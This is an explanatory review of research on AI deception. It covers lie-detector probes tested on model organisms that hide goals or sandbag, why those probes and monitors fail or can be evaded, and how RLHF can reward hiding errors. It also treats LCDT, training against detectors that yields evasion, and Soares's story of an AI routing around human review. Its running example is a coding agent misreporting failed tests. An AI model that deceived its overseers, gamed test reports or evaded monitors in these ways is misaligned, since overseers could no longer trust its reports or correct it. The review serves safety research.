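| Apollo probe | Activations as the model gives its answer | 85% | 52% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated questions | How strongly the model leans towards yes or no on 50 irrelevant questions | 85% | 50% |

The instructed lies came from about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, given under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. This is mildly reassuring, because more capable models might have been better liars, but the result covers only lies that the researchers asked for.

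The detectors failed on trained lies for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues produced the gender secret with a prompt instead of training, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored near chance, so this kind of lie was too different from the ones they were built on. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 85%, which suggests that training caused its earlier failure.

The judge did best on trained lies, at 82%, but it had an unfair advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that showed up in the written reasoning, which the judge could read. They point out that this is hard to avoid. Researchers must detect a lie somehow before they can prove that a model is lying, so every test set favours lies that at least one method can catch.

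Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about belief. A safety argument might need a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal of escaping". A detector that is right 65% of the time can't justify that claim. Even on instructed lies, their best detector that didn't read the model's reasoning reached only 91% on GLM 5.1, a large open model. No one had trained the model organisms to avoid detection, which would have made the test harder. They think detectors could more plausibly help auditors who also have other evidence.

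### Looking only for knowing falsehoods

*Telling FIBS*, by Oskar Hollinsworth, Alex Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, takes the first workaround. Let *r* be a model's final response, *S* the set of statements that *r* asserts, and *C* everything that came before, including the model's reasoning. The transcript contains a knowing falsehood for model *M* if, for at least one statement *s* in *S*,

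Bel_M(¬*s* | *C*),

which means that *M*, given *C*, believes *s* to be false. The paper accepts any one of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- **Context.** The transcript contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool.
- **Neutral questioning.** The model says it once the researchers remove whatever was pushing it to say the opposite.
- **Training.** The model has mastered training data that it could master only by taking it to be true.

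An agent that reports "all ten tests pass" when its log shows two failures has stated a knowing falsehood. Because the log is in the transcript, an auditor can label the report without knowing anything else about the model. When a model denies having a hidden goal, the denial is harder to label, because the same words could be true of one model and false of another.

The first kind of evidence is convenient, but relying on it would count some honest errors as knowing falsehoods, because an agent can misread a log that clearly shows two failures. Assuming that the agent knows what is in its log may be a fair approximation for a capable model with a short log, but it is a poor one for a thousand pages of output. The definition also deliberately excludes "the eight core tests pass".

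Narrowing the target let the team collect far more examples. They trained several kinds of probe on 163,016 transcripts and estimated that fewer than 1% of the transcripts were mislabeled. They report results as AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive example, such as a lie, higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Test | What the probe had to find | AUROC |
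|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | Steps in which an agent pursued a secret side task | 98.7% |
| BashArena | The same, in a different set of tasks | 98.0% |
| Political questions | False answers by Chinese models on sensitive topics | At least 98%, except on the smallest model |
| Hidden goals | Denials of a goal that the model really had | 63% to 99.7%, depending on the organism |

In the first two tests, the strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions scored 97.7% and 97.6%. The gap widens when false alarms must be rare. At thresholds that flagged 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a monitor using Kimi K3, another large model. Running a probe also costs far less.

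These tests don't quite show that the probes caught agents trying to deceive anyone. The researchers had instructed the agents to pursue the side tasks. After each step, the researchers added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, wrote in the answers "Yes" and "No" themselves, and compared the probe's scores for the two. A high score shows that something in the activations marks "No" as the wrong answer. That is useful for catching sabotage even if the agent wouldn't have told the lie.

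The hidden-goal test used seven of the organisms from Cooney and colleagues and added a new one. On a comparison close to theirs, the best probe reached a median AUROC of 94%, against 75% for the Did-You-Lie probe, so weak probes probably explain some of the earlier pessimism. But on the paper's main comparison, measuring how strongly the organism leaned towards admitting the lie worked about as well as the probe, with both at around 91%.

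The worst result, 63%, was for the organism that pretends to be bad at maths. *Telling FIBS* suggests that the probe was right and the label was wrong, because this organism may not believe it has the goal when it denies having it. When the transcript included an example of the organism underperforming, the figure rose to 93%. This organism was also the hardest for a different kind of detector. Yet Cooney and colleagues found the strongest evidence of a belief that carried over to new questions in the maths organisms. Two careful teams can therefore disagree about whether the same model is lying. Without an independent measure of the model's belief, any missed lie could be explained in the same way.

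When the prompt says that the customer is on the paid tier, the new organism steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. For customers on the free tier, it behaves normally. The probe flagged 94% of the denials on the paid tier, 2% of the same denials on the free tier and 2% of honest answers. The paper suggests that the free-tier persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, its denial isn't a lie, but an auditor who talked only to this persona would never learn about Bird Labs.

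### What are the probes responding to?

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data, which may not be honesty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) checked this with 8,916 responses from three models playing 15 characters who believe false things, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. By this standard, the flat-earther lies about the shape of the Earth, even though the character is sincere. They chose this definition because a user gets the same wrong information whether or not the character is sincere.

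Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, most of which did well at first, with AUROCs between 86% and 94%. But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character, and every true one followed an ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the type of prompt. When the researchers put the true and false answers after the same character prompt, the Did-You-Lie probe fell from 90% to 33%, which is worse than guessing because it usually rated the true answer as the lie. Another fell from 86% to 44%, while two hardly changed.

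To find out what the probes had learned, they built tests that separated truth from something that usually accompanies it. In one, the user asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The model's possible answers are "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which follows the instruction but is wrong. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful, apparently because they had learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions. The exception did badly on other tests. Other tests also showed that some probes responded to how likely the words were, or to what the character believed.

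von Klinski and colleagues then trained a simple probe on data that included prompts demanding false answers, so that obedience no longer pointed to truth. On Llama 3.3 70B it scored 98% with the original prompts, almost the same with shared prompts, and 100% on the three tests for shortcuts. The perfect scores aren't surprising, since they had designed the training data to remove those shortcuts, but the improvement with the characters is more impressive. Others probably remain. On one model, the Did-You-Lie probe passed all three shortcut tests almost perfectly and still scored only 17% when the prompts were shared.

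*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a control experiment in which the responses stated nothing that could be true or false, so none of them could be a lie. Probes could still identify which instruction the model had received. A high score for separating honest from dishonest instructions therefore doesn't establish that a probe detects lies.

The hardest version of this problem is a lie that uses exactly the same words as an honest reply. In November 2026, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied cases where a model says "I do not know the answer." Sometimes this is true, and sometimes the model is refusing to reveal a hazardous answer that it knows. They compared two directions in the model's activation space:

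- The **persona direction** runs from the average activations of honest characters to those of deceptive ones.
- The **knowledge direction** runs from questions that nobody can answer to questions that the model can. The researchers wrote the same denial after every question, so the wording of the reply couldn't give the difference away.

Persona directions were often good at ranking lies above honest statements across a broad benchmark, but for lies about knowledge their scores depended mostly on the wording. On Llama 3.3 70B, a direction built from characters who deny what they know flagged 88% of false denials and 95% of honest ones. The table shows how well this knowledge direction separated false denials from honest ones when the wording matched. The last column gives the level that only one in 40 random directions exceeded.

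| Model | Knowledge direction (AUROC) | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 73% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 84% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59% | 62% |

The random directions are a useful baseline because they show that an arbitrary direction can score 73%. On Llama, the three main persona directions did no better than that. Only the results on Llama and Mistral give reasonably clear evidence for the knowledge direction, and the test for Gemma contained just 34 lies. The false and honest denials also answered different questions, so some of the difference between them could come from the topics.

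Still, the approach has some merit. In the logicians' terms, a knowing falsehood combines what an agent says with what it believes, and Al Zami and colleagues try to measure the belief separately. An auditor can read the denial and only needs to find out whether the model knows the answer. The method does not show why the model denied it.

### How many alarms would be false?

As with human judges, the value of a detector depends on how common lies are. Let *b* be the share of replies that are lies, *t* the share of lies that the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest replies that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

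*bt* / [*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie, and a detector catches 95% of lies and flags 1% of honest replies. Out of 100,000 replies, 100 are lies, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest replies, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

| Lies | Share of lies caught | Share of honest replies flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
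|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 in 50 | 95% | 1% | 66% |

The third row uses the typical performance on hidden goals of the best probe in *Telling FIBS*. The last row uses the approximate rate at which coding agents seriously misrepresent their success.

Few detectors come close to catching 95% of lies while flagging only a small share of honest replies. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified work with an AUROC of 97.9%. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. It read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts Gemini had written, so it couldn't have had direct access to what Gemini believed. Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors at thresholds that flagged 1% of each data set's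 honest answers, and none caught half of the lies on any model. One of their probes had an AUROC of 93.6% on false denials but caught none of the 139 false denials at the benchmark's standard threshold.

AUROC can be high in these cases because it averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would raise far too many alarms to be useful. The threshold is also easy to set incorrectly. An earlier paper reported that the Apollo probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold using scores for individual words instead of whole replies. When they corrected this, the figure fell to 73.2%.

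False alarms are a bigger problem in long jobs. If a detector checks every step and flags 1% of innocent ones, a job with 50 innocent steps has about a 40% chance of raising at least one alarm, assuming the errors are independent. They probably aren't, so the real figure may be lower, but a company should measure false alarms per job as well as per step.

A detector is still useful when only 9% of its alarms are correct. Someone who reads the 1,094 flagged replies will find 95 of the 100 lies without reading the other 98,906 replies. If a second check has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, both checks will flag about 90 lies and 10 honest replies, so 90% of the remaining alarms will be correct. Two probes trained on similar data would tend to make the same mistakes. For coding agents, comparing the agent's report with the test log is a much better second check than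 another such probe.

### Unclear concepts and poor generalisation

Better training data would fix some of these failures, but others would remain until researchers agreed on what they were looking for. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether people who define lying differently would give the example the same label.

Nobody's definition of lying makes it a lie to say that 7 and 6 are 13, so a probe that prefers "[11]" has learned the wrong thing. So has a detector that flags honest denials because of their wording. These are ordinary failures of generalisation, and the probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained shows that more careful data can fix at least some of them.

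Definitions of lying conflict when a model plays a flat-earther. Von Klinski and colleagues call the character's claims lies because the ordinary assistant knows they are false. Cooney and colleagues require the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies, so if it has taken on the character's beliefs, it isn't lying. In that case, a probe that doesn't flag the claims would be wrong under the first definition and right under the second, and more data couldn't resolve the conflict. Developers have to choose a definition, and those protecting users from misinformation would probably choose the first, while those looking for a scheming model would probably choose the second.

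The two teams broadly agree that a lie requires a contrary belief, but disagree about whether the maths organism has one. To resolve this, they need a better way to measure belief, preferably one that doesn't rely on the detector they are testing. A clearer definition of lying wouldn't settle it.

A deception detector can also work as intended and still miss a hostile model. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two models that behave in equally hostile ways, one of which produces justifications for its hostility. In the middle layers, a probe for deceptive intent flagged that model only 21% of the time, compared with 96% for the other hostile model and 33% for the unaltered model. The paper argues that the model with justifications wasn't hiding anything and that its activations lacked the sign of inner conflict that the probe relied on. If that model believed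 its own justifications, there was no deception for the probe to detect. A company that wanted to catch hostile models would need to test for hostility directly.

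## Can a system be trained or designed not to deceive?

Developers would rather have an agent that doesn't deceive than a detector that catches deception afterwards. But training such an agent also requires a definition of deception, because designers can reward or penalise only what they can recognise. If they can recognise only false statements, then when two of ten tests fail, training will discourage the agent from saying "all ten tests pass" but not from saying "the eight core tests pass", which is true but omits the failures.

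Even organisms without minds can exploit a poor test. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast his simulated organisms replicated. After each mutation, he measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test and resume afterwards. He eventually succeeded by watching for the fast replication itself and stopping it.

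Automatic scoring can go wrong too. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model never loses by guessing. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when training with automatically checkable rewards teaches a model to bluff.

### What if the evaluator sees only part of the work?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of results, a program learns to predict which they prefer, and the model is trained to score well with that program. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what this teaches the model when people can't see everything it did.

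Suppose the agent produces a course of events *s*, which is really worth *G*(*s*). The evaluator sees only an observation *O*(*s*), such as a log. She considers what might have produced that log and averages over the possibilities:

*G*obs(*s*) = Σ B(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)) × *G*(*s*′),

where B is her credence in each possible course of events *s*′. Given enough comparisons, RLHF favours the policy whose work looks best to her, which may not be the policy whose work is best.

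Let E⁺ be the average amount by which she overestimates a policy's work, and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates it. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the best one:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better than the best policy, and its E⁺ is higher.
- **Overjustification:** the policy is worth less than the best policy, and its E⁻ is lower.

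Overjustification means giving up too much to make a good impression. For example, a PhD student might spend an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work. The adviser ends up well informed, but the two of them have no time left to plan the next steps.

Their main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. If RLHF selects a policy that isn't really the best, and the best policy isn't among those that look best, the selected policy must show at least one of the two failures. For any policy, apparent value minus true value equals E⁺ − E⁻. The selected policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best one, so this difference is larger. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

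In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver for a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on the graphics card. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, which keeps a failure out of the log, and we can set the penalty for hiding a failure at 1. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. Her suspicion is the probability she assigns to a hidden failure.

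| What the agent does | True value (50% chance of success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value | True value (10% chance of success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs everything | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

With an even chance of success, the true expected value of hiding errors is ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3. But when the installation fails, the evaluator sees only a silent log and values it at ½ × 1 + ½ × (−5) = −2. The evaluator therefore overestimates the policy's value as ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5, and RLHF trains the agent to hide errors, which is an example of deceptive inflation.

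If her suspicion were above five-sixths, RLHF would train the agent to log honestly here. But when the CUDA installation will probably fail, the same suspicion causes a problem called overjustification. The agent should stop after installing the driver, but a silent log now looks very bad to her, so RLHF trains the agent to attempt a nearly hopeless installation and log the failure.

One remedy is to have the learning program account for what the evaluator couldn't see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small cases, assuming they knew exactly what the evaluator believed. The program found the best policy in three cases but failed in the fourth, where the chances were even. In that case, a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so her choices can't show which she would prefer.

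Lang and colleagues base their definition of deception on Park's, which doesn't require intention. Their version covers misleading truths and silence, but only when these make the agent's work seem better than it is. They also measure a policy against the best one, so an agent that misleads its evaluator no more than the best policy would doesn't count as committing deceptive inflation.

### Can a design remove the reason to deceive?

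Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger tried to design an agent that would have no reason to deceive anyone. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), they argue that nobody can define deception well enough to forbid it directly. They propose a broader rule that forbids the agent from planning around how its actions will affect other agents' decisions.

In causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the best expected consequences. LCDT, or "lonely" causal decision theory, adds a step before this choice. In its causal diagram, the agent cuts the last arrow on every path from its current decision to another agent's decision or to one of its own later decisions. It then uses a fixed guess about what those agents will do.

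In the causal game from earlier, the coding agent gets 2 if the program ships and 1 for an accurate report. The supervisor ships the program unless the agent reports a failure. When two tests fail, an ordinary agent expects 2 for hiding the failures and 1 for admitting them, so it hides them. An LCDT agent assumes that the supervisor will ship with some fixed probability *s*, whatever it reports. It therefore expects 2*s* for hiding the failures and 2*s* + 1 for admitting them, so it admits them.

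Shimi and Hubinger also consider an agent that can't tell whether an overseer is watching. Misbehaving under supervision gives it a reward of 1 and ends the run, while misbehaving after release gives it 4. An ordinary agent has some reason to behave well and wait. An LCDT agent doesn't believe it can influence the overseer, so it misbehaves from the start. Shimi and Hubinger want this result because developers can then see the bad behaviour in training and correct it.

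LCDT has serious drawbacks. An LCDT agent wouldn't ask someone to open a door, because it wouldn't expect the request to make any difference. If the coding agent's payoff depended only on shipping, both reports would be worth 2*s* and the agent would have no reason to prefer the honest one. Shimi and Hubinger suggest having such agents simulate trustworthy people by predicting what those people would do. The simulation would reproduce any deception by the person it copied, but the agent would have no motive to add its own.

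The design also depends on labelling the agents in the diagram correctly. If the agent models its supervisor as a collection of neurons, with no part labelled as a decision-maker, LCDT permits the agent to manipulate her.

One reader raised two other problems in the comments. If an LCDT agent considers burning someone's kite, it must assume that this won't affect the owner's decision to fly it, so its model contains a person flying a kite that no longer exists. Hubinger accepted this incoherence because it arises only at the moment of decision and the agent can still learn from an accurate model. The reader also pointed out that the agent might delete itself to free disk space, since it assumes that this won't change what its future self does. Hubinger replied that the agent would do so in training, where developers could fix it.

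A case about buttons seems more damaging. Suppose an agent secretly swaps the functions of two buttons. The swap changes what the buttons do but not which one anyone presses, so LCDT allows it. A coding agent could similarly alter the release software so that "hold" ships the program. The supervisor would press "hold" and falsely believe she had stopped the release. Shimi replied that the agent would have no reason to hide the change. That may make the change easier to catch, but the supervisor would still have a false belief, so the ban doesn't cover everything it was meant to.

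LCDT is a decision rule, and developers would still need a way to train a model to follow it. On the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed MONA, a training method that also relies on short-sightedness. The agent learns to pursue only immediate reward, and the foresight comes from an overseer's approval. MONA targets multi-step schemes, so it wouldn't obviously prevent a single misleading report that wins approval.

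### Does training with a lie detector produce honesty?

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when developers use a lie detector to help choose which answers to reward. They built about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an app's log records that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is no.

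They trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, the truth earned 1 and a detected lie earned −1. These rewards represent a company whose cheap human labellers prefer pleasing lies, but whose detector sends the lies it catches to an expert. They then trained small Llama models with GRPO or DPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from those that score best. In DPO, it learns from a fixed set of paired answers. The table shows results for three of the trained models on the same 100 prompts.

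| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The GRPO models must have learned to tell the kinds of lies the detector missed, because otherwise lying would have earned them less than telling the truth. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*, which is less than the reward of 1 for telling the truth whenever *t* is above a third. Yet the GRPO models lied in most answers even when the detector had caught around 70% of the original lies.

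Honesty also depended on the strength of the penalty for drifting from a trusted reference model. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty kept the model mostly honest, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. With the weakest penalty, every answer followed one odd template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest".

Models trained with DPO lied in fewer than 25% of answers with realistic detectors, but this may not mean that DPO removes the incentive to lie. Lang and colleagues' theorem also applies to DPO with unlimited data. A DPO model can't try out answers and see which ones fool the detector, so it may just be worse at finding lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave also expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn to evade a detector, although they found no clear trend across the three small sizes they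 tested.

The experiment's definition of deception covers only answers that the earlier context directly contradicts. This makes labelling easy, but it leaves out misleading truths, omissions and the model's intentions. A coding agent trained this way could learn to replace the false claim "all ten tests pass" with "the eight core tests pass", and the change would count as a success.

Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, a strong penalty for drifting from the original model, and a second monitor that plays no part in training. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by their colleagues at FAR.AI, argues that detectors that read a model's internals could help make models safer as well as test them. The second monitor seems particularly important because a developer who uses one detector for both jobs won't know whether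 a low score means the model is honest or is evading the detector.

### Training against covert actions and for confessions

Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained models against covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information. This definition covers more than contradicting the context, and would include "the eight core tests pass" if the agent chose those words to hide the failures. It doesn't cover failures omitted out of habit, and it doesn't require anyone to end up with a false belief.

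It is hard to tell whether such training has worked, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) calls this a standing problem for behavioural tests of scheming, and reports that reinforcement learning can strengthen a tendency to behave differently under oversight. Its model organism rarely wrote that it might be in a test, doing so in 0% to 1% of episodes on one benchmark, compared with 6% to 23% for the original model and a control. An auditor who looked only for such remarks would therefore have had little warning.

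Another approach is to train models to admit what they have done. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work at OpenAI by Joglekar and colleagues, who had models write a separate confession after each answer and rewarded it for honesty, however well the model had done the task. The confessions missed little of the misbehaviour. Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Encouragingly, the models also became more willing to admit hidden goals, which the training had not covered.

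*Split Personality Training* puts an honest persona in a small set of extra weights, which developers switch off while the main model works. Training the persona therefore can't make the main model worse at its job or more honest. A coding agent might still report that ten tests passed and leave the honest persona to reveal the failures. All these methods treat deception as something a model could admit to, but an agent may have nothing to confess if it doesn't regard a statement like "the eight core tests pass" as misleading.

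### Can harmless steps add up to deception?

Nate Soares argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that training against deception could fail even if developers could read an AI's thoughts. He imagines an AI that sends instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it to drop any thought that leads towards deceiving the people who run it. The story then goes as follows:

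1. The AI notices that very long instructions cause delays. The cause is that people are reviewing them, but its training stops it from thinking about that.
2. It studies which instructions cause delays, and its reasoning keeps breaking off whenever it comes close to the idea of avoiding review.
3. It treats these interruptions as an ordinary fault. It translates the problem into an abstract network, as it has done for strategy games, with a point for each operator and a number for how carefully that operator checks.
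4. It finds a solution in the network, which is to send the instructions on a certain weekday, after a dozen much smaller requests.

The AI has now avoided scrutiny without having any thought that its developers could recognise as deceptive. Each step is also useful for other problems, so training the AI not to take such steps would make it much less capable. On Soares's account, the trouble arises because misleading the operators does in fact help the AI reach its goal. An AI that is good at exploiting useful facts may eventually exploit that one.

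A coding agent could do something similar more simply. It might learn that supervisors approve short reports faster, and cut the account of the failed tests because it is the longest passage. The traditional definition wouldn't count this as deception if the agent never considered what the supervisor would believe. A functional definition would, if supervisors approve the shorter reports because the failures are missing. Engineers could look for this without examining the agent's reasoning, by guaranteeing approval in some runs and checking whether its reports mention the failures again.

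Soares admits his story is fanciful, and it is an argument rather than evidence. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked why the AI would take such an exotic route instead of a more mundane one. He also thought most people working on the problem want to train an AI to report its reasoning faithfully, not just to punish deception. Soares replied that shallow training for faithful reports could fail in the same way, because the AI might understand its own reasoning but not care about reporting it. Cundy and Gleave's results give Soares's general point some support, since their models found gaps in a detector without anyone pointing them out.

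Soares sees two ways to keep an AI from deceiving. Developers could make deception unhelpful to the AI, for example by scoring a coding agent's report against the log and ignoring whether the program ships. Or they could ensure that the AI never combines its skills in a way that exploits deception, which he thinks would require a very deep understanding of how the AI thinks.

Some readers reply that the AI in the story has only one real aim, to get the experiments done. Its honesty is a set of reflexes, so it treats them as faults to work around. An AI that also had honesty as an aim would use its intelligence to pursue honesty too. It would search its plans for ways they might mislead someone and count each one as a success. When its reasoning kept breaking off, it would check whether it was about to avoid a review.

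Nobody knows how to reliably give an AI the aim of not deceiving. Punishing deception also punishes getting caught, so the AI may learn to avoid getting caught while still deceiving. Punishment could also discourage it from checking its plans for deception, much as people avoid looking for flaws in ideas they like. Rewarding an AI for finding its own lapses might work better, and training AIs to confess is a step in that direction.

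The two aims would also compete. An agent that maximises log *A* + log *B*, where *A* is its progress on the task and *B* is its honesty, will never give up either one completely. But if every gain in one means an equal loss in the other, it will settle for half of each. The agent could therefore keep honesty as an aim and still put the task first in many decisions.

Even an AI that cared only about honesty would need to understand what honesty requires. If it had learned that honesty means never saying anything false, it could examine a true but misleading report, such as "the eight core tests pass", in good faith and find nothing to correct.

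## What must a formal theory capture, and is one needed?

An AI that aims to be honest needs to know which reports are deceptive, and so do the people who train and check it. One way to judge a theory of deception is to try it on short cases. Thormann does this with two conditions used earlier by Dung and by Artiga and Paternotte. The error condition requires a definition to exclude ordinary mistakes. The extensional condition favours a definition that matches what researchers commonly call deception. Researchers often disagree about what counts as deception, so a set of test cases should also record their disagreements.

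In each case below, a supervisor relies on a coding agent's report about ten tests.

| Case | What happens | Is it deception? | Do informed people agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The agent misreads its log and reports ten passes | No | Mostly, though some auditors count it |
| Plain lie | It knows that two tests failed and reports ten passes so that she will ship | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading truth | It says "the eight core tests pass", for the same reason | Yes | Yes, but not on whether it is also a lie |
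| Omission | It leaves the tests out, so that she will go on assuming they passed | Yes, if she could expect to hear about them | No |
| Helpful falsehood | Two tests failed, she thinks eight did, and it tells her that one did | Yes, about the number | No |
| Indifference to truth | It never runs the tests and reports ten passes | Yes, about having run them | No |
| Reflex mimicry | It ends every report with "all tests pass", because this fooled the graders in training | Yes, but not strategic deception | No |
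| Role-play | She asks for a story, and an engineer in it falsely claims ten passes | No | Yes, but not on harder versions |
| Self-deception | It writes "tests fine" in its notes and later believes them | Only if it wrote the note in order to be believed | No |
| Joint misleading | Three agents each report something true, and together they convince her that nothing is broken | Yes, by the group, if they chose their reports for that effect | No |

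### Why the disputed cases are hard

Disagreements about omission are mostly about what the supervisor could expect. If she asked only for a spelling correction, the agent has little reason to mention the tests, but if she asked whether the program was ready to ship, its silence about them misleads her.

The helpful falsehood moves the listener closer to the truth, so the agent would not count as deceptive if deception were measured by what she loses. But the agent gave her a belief it knew to be false, and she would probably trust its next report less if she found out. A developer could decide to allow such falsehoods and still call them deception.

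An agent may report that ten tests passed when it never ran them. Some definitions don't count this as deception if the agent has no view about whether the tests would pass. But the report also implies that somebody ran the tests, and the agent's own record shows that nobody did. The agent is therefore deceiving the reader about the evidence, even if all ten tests would have passed. If it has lost that record and is only reporting passes out of habit, it is careless rather than deceptive.

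*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* illustrates reflex mimicry with an image generator trained against a second network whose task is to spot fakes. The generator gets better at fooling the second network but never decides to fool it. This counts as deception under a definition based on function but not under the traditional one. A developer should probably count such mimicry as deception but record it separately from planned deception.

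Role-play is easy to classify when the reader asked for fiction, but harder when researchers write a scene in which the model deceives an imaginary manager. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor playing a gangster, whose crimes on stage are little evidence of how the actor behaves elsewhere. Shkolnikov requires an intent to mislead but allows the objective to come from outside the system, so a goal supplied by a prompt wouldn't rule out deceit. Berger and Dung point out that the role-play view has many versions, which researchers apply inconsistently.

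*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a case in which a user asks for a single-letter answer to a multiple-choice question and says that the correct answer will help them build a weapon. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Someone who labelled only the letter would call this deception, even though Gemma had revealed its intent. A sensible test for role-play is whether anyone outside the fiction could believe the falsehood. If the engineer's speech ends up in a message to a real customer, the customer doesn't know that it is fiction.

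Self-deception looks paradoxical. Sarkadi explains that a deceiver needs a model of its target's mind. If the target is the deceiver itself, that model is complete and includes the plan to deceive, so the plan should fail. Software can avoid this problem more easily than people can, because a long job may pass through several stages that share only written notes. An early stage can then mislead a later one, much as one agent misleads another. The final report would be sincere, so a lie detector that checked only that report would miss the deception.

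*Lying with Truths* (2026) describes how several agents can also mislead a target by each supplying true pieces of a false story. One agent might tell a supervisor that the core tests pass, another that there are no new errors since yesterday, and a third that the program is packaged for release. An auditor who examined the agents one at a time could clear all three. Sarkadi lists what such a group would have to settle, including who withholds what, who speaks first and whether they share their models of the target. If the agents settled none of this and merely summarised their own parts of the job, they misled the supervisor by accident, and the company needs a better reporting system.

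### Seven requirements

These verdicts suggest seven things that a theory would need.

1. **A testable account of belief.** The honest error and the plain lie can use exactly the same words, so only the agent's belief separates them.
2. **A graded account of purpose.** A habit, a half-formed aim and a worked-out plan can all produce "all tests pass". Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, treat purpose as a spectrum. At the strategic end, they want evidence that the system has an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and chooses its output for that reason.
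3. **A model of the target.** Whether a story or a set of true statements misleads anyone depends on what its readers know and what they infer.
4. **Coverage of acts and silence.** An agent can mislead by editing a test file or saying nothing.
5. **A baseline.** Every summary leaves its reader wrong about something, and so does a teacher who starts with simplified physics. A theory needs a standard for what the target was owed or could reasonably expect.
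6. **Robustness to a target who adapts.** Telling the supervisor that an agent hides failures shouldn't automatically clear the agent. The theory should also cover an agent that predicts when she will see through one trick and switches to another.
7. **Quantities that engineers can measure in a trained network.** They have the model's weights, its outputs, its logs and its readers. A term that they can't connect to any of these won't help them test a detector.

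The table scores the accounts from earlier sections against these requirements. "Theological" includes the Jewish law on false impressions, and the belief column refers to the deceiver's belief. A question mark means the score is open to dispute.

| Account | Belief | Purpose | Target | Acts and silence | Baseline | Adapting target | Measurable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theological | No | Partly? | Partly | Yes? | Partly? | No | No |
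| Psychological | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
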